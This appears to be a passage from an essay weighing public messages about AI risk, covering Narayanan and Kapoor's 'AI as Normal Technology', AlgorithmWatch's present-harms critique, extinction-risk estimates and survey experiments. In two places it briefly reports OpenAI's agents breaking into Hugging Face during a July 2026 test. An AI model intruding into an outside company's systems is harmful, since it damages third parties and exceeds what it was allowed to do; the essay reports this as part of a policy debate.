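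Most people probably agree with Amodei that AI development should be slower. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* preferred international regulation. Trump replied to Amodei that America has to win. The security official's similar argument did not persuade people in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, but that was in 2018, before most Americans had used a chatbot. None of these studies tested how people respond when the person asking for a slower pace runs an AI company.

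### Treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products, which is slower, and from getting people and organisations to adopt the products, which is slower still. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

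They also doubt that a more intelligent system would automatically gain power over people, who can audit it, limit its access and use AI tools of their own. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they oppose trying to keep the technology in a few hands.

Of the five answers, this one is the least useful to a founder or speculative investor. If change takes decades and rivals can catch up, nobody wins everything by being first. Companies also lose the excuse that they are racing to save humanity.

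The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption limits the risks of AI. OpenAI's agents broke into the company during a test, before any customer had used them for anything similar, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, and that the world coped with it. They may be right, but their argument depends on such failures staying small enough to learn from.

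A calm message can also serve a seller. Jensen Huang, who has compared AI to a microwave oven, sells AI chips. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation and criticize the industry's claims, but a listener can ignore those parts as easily as a founder ignores Yudkowsky's request to stop. None of the experiments described here tested Narayanan and Kapoor's message. People in Hoes and Gilardi's comparison group, who saw no headlines, also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so many people may already hold a view close to that message.

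### Leading with present harms and concentrated power

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, objects above all to the assumption that superintelligence is coming (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The group argues that once people accept this assumption, the only question left is how to align the machine with human values, and citizens no longer get to decide what kinds of AI they want or who should build them. AlgorithmWatch wants AGI to be treated as an outcome that policy can promote or avoid.

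Loi and colleagues also criticise the arithmetic behind some warnings. If an advocate multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all future generations, no present concern can compete, although the 1% is a personal judgement and not a measured frequency. They point out that the extinction scenario suits companies, because they lose nothing if AI stays under control and profits won't matter if it doesn't. They would rather have governments assess AI's effects on fundamental rights, and have journalists and researchers investigate issues such as data centres, the conditions of workers who train AI and discrimination by algorithms. They still take long-term risks seriously and suggest that damage to rights and democracy could leave societies unable to deal with an existential threat.

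The objection to counting future generations in the expected loss doesn't apply to everyone who fears extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That implies an expected loss of over 800 million people who are alive now, which would be enough to make it the most important problem in the world. One can say that his number is a guess, but that is a dispute about evidence. If he is right, rules about discrimination and data centres would not prevent the disaster.

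El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a cruder version of the case. The paper separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated computing power, from speculative ones, and calls fear of extinction an ideological distraction. Its evidence is weak. To show diminishing returns, El Louadi notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, but gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum. Also, within eight months of the paper, an AI had attacked an outside company, a risk the paper had classed as speculative.

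The experiments support leading with present harms to get people's attention. People in Hoes and Gilardi's studies worried more about present harms than about extinction, and messages about jobs and children did best in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues. The experiments give much less support to AlgorithmWatch's argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because such talk did not reduce people's concern about them. Surveys of individuals cannot show whether it diverts money and officials' time.

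Like AlgorithmWatch, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend emphasizing present harms, but for a different purpose. They want public pressure over jobs and children to produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. That might work, but parents who are angry about chatbots will probably get child-safety rules, which would do little to stop a laboratory from training a more capable model. Campaigners who hide their main fear behind a more popular one also risk losing trust when people notice.

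Warnings about present harms can also create hype. Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, for instance, could appeal to employers. Of the themes that did well with the public, harm to children would be the hardest for a company to turn into a sales pitch.
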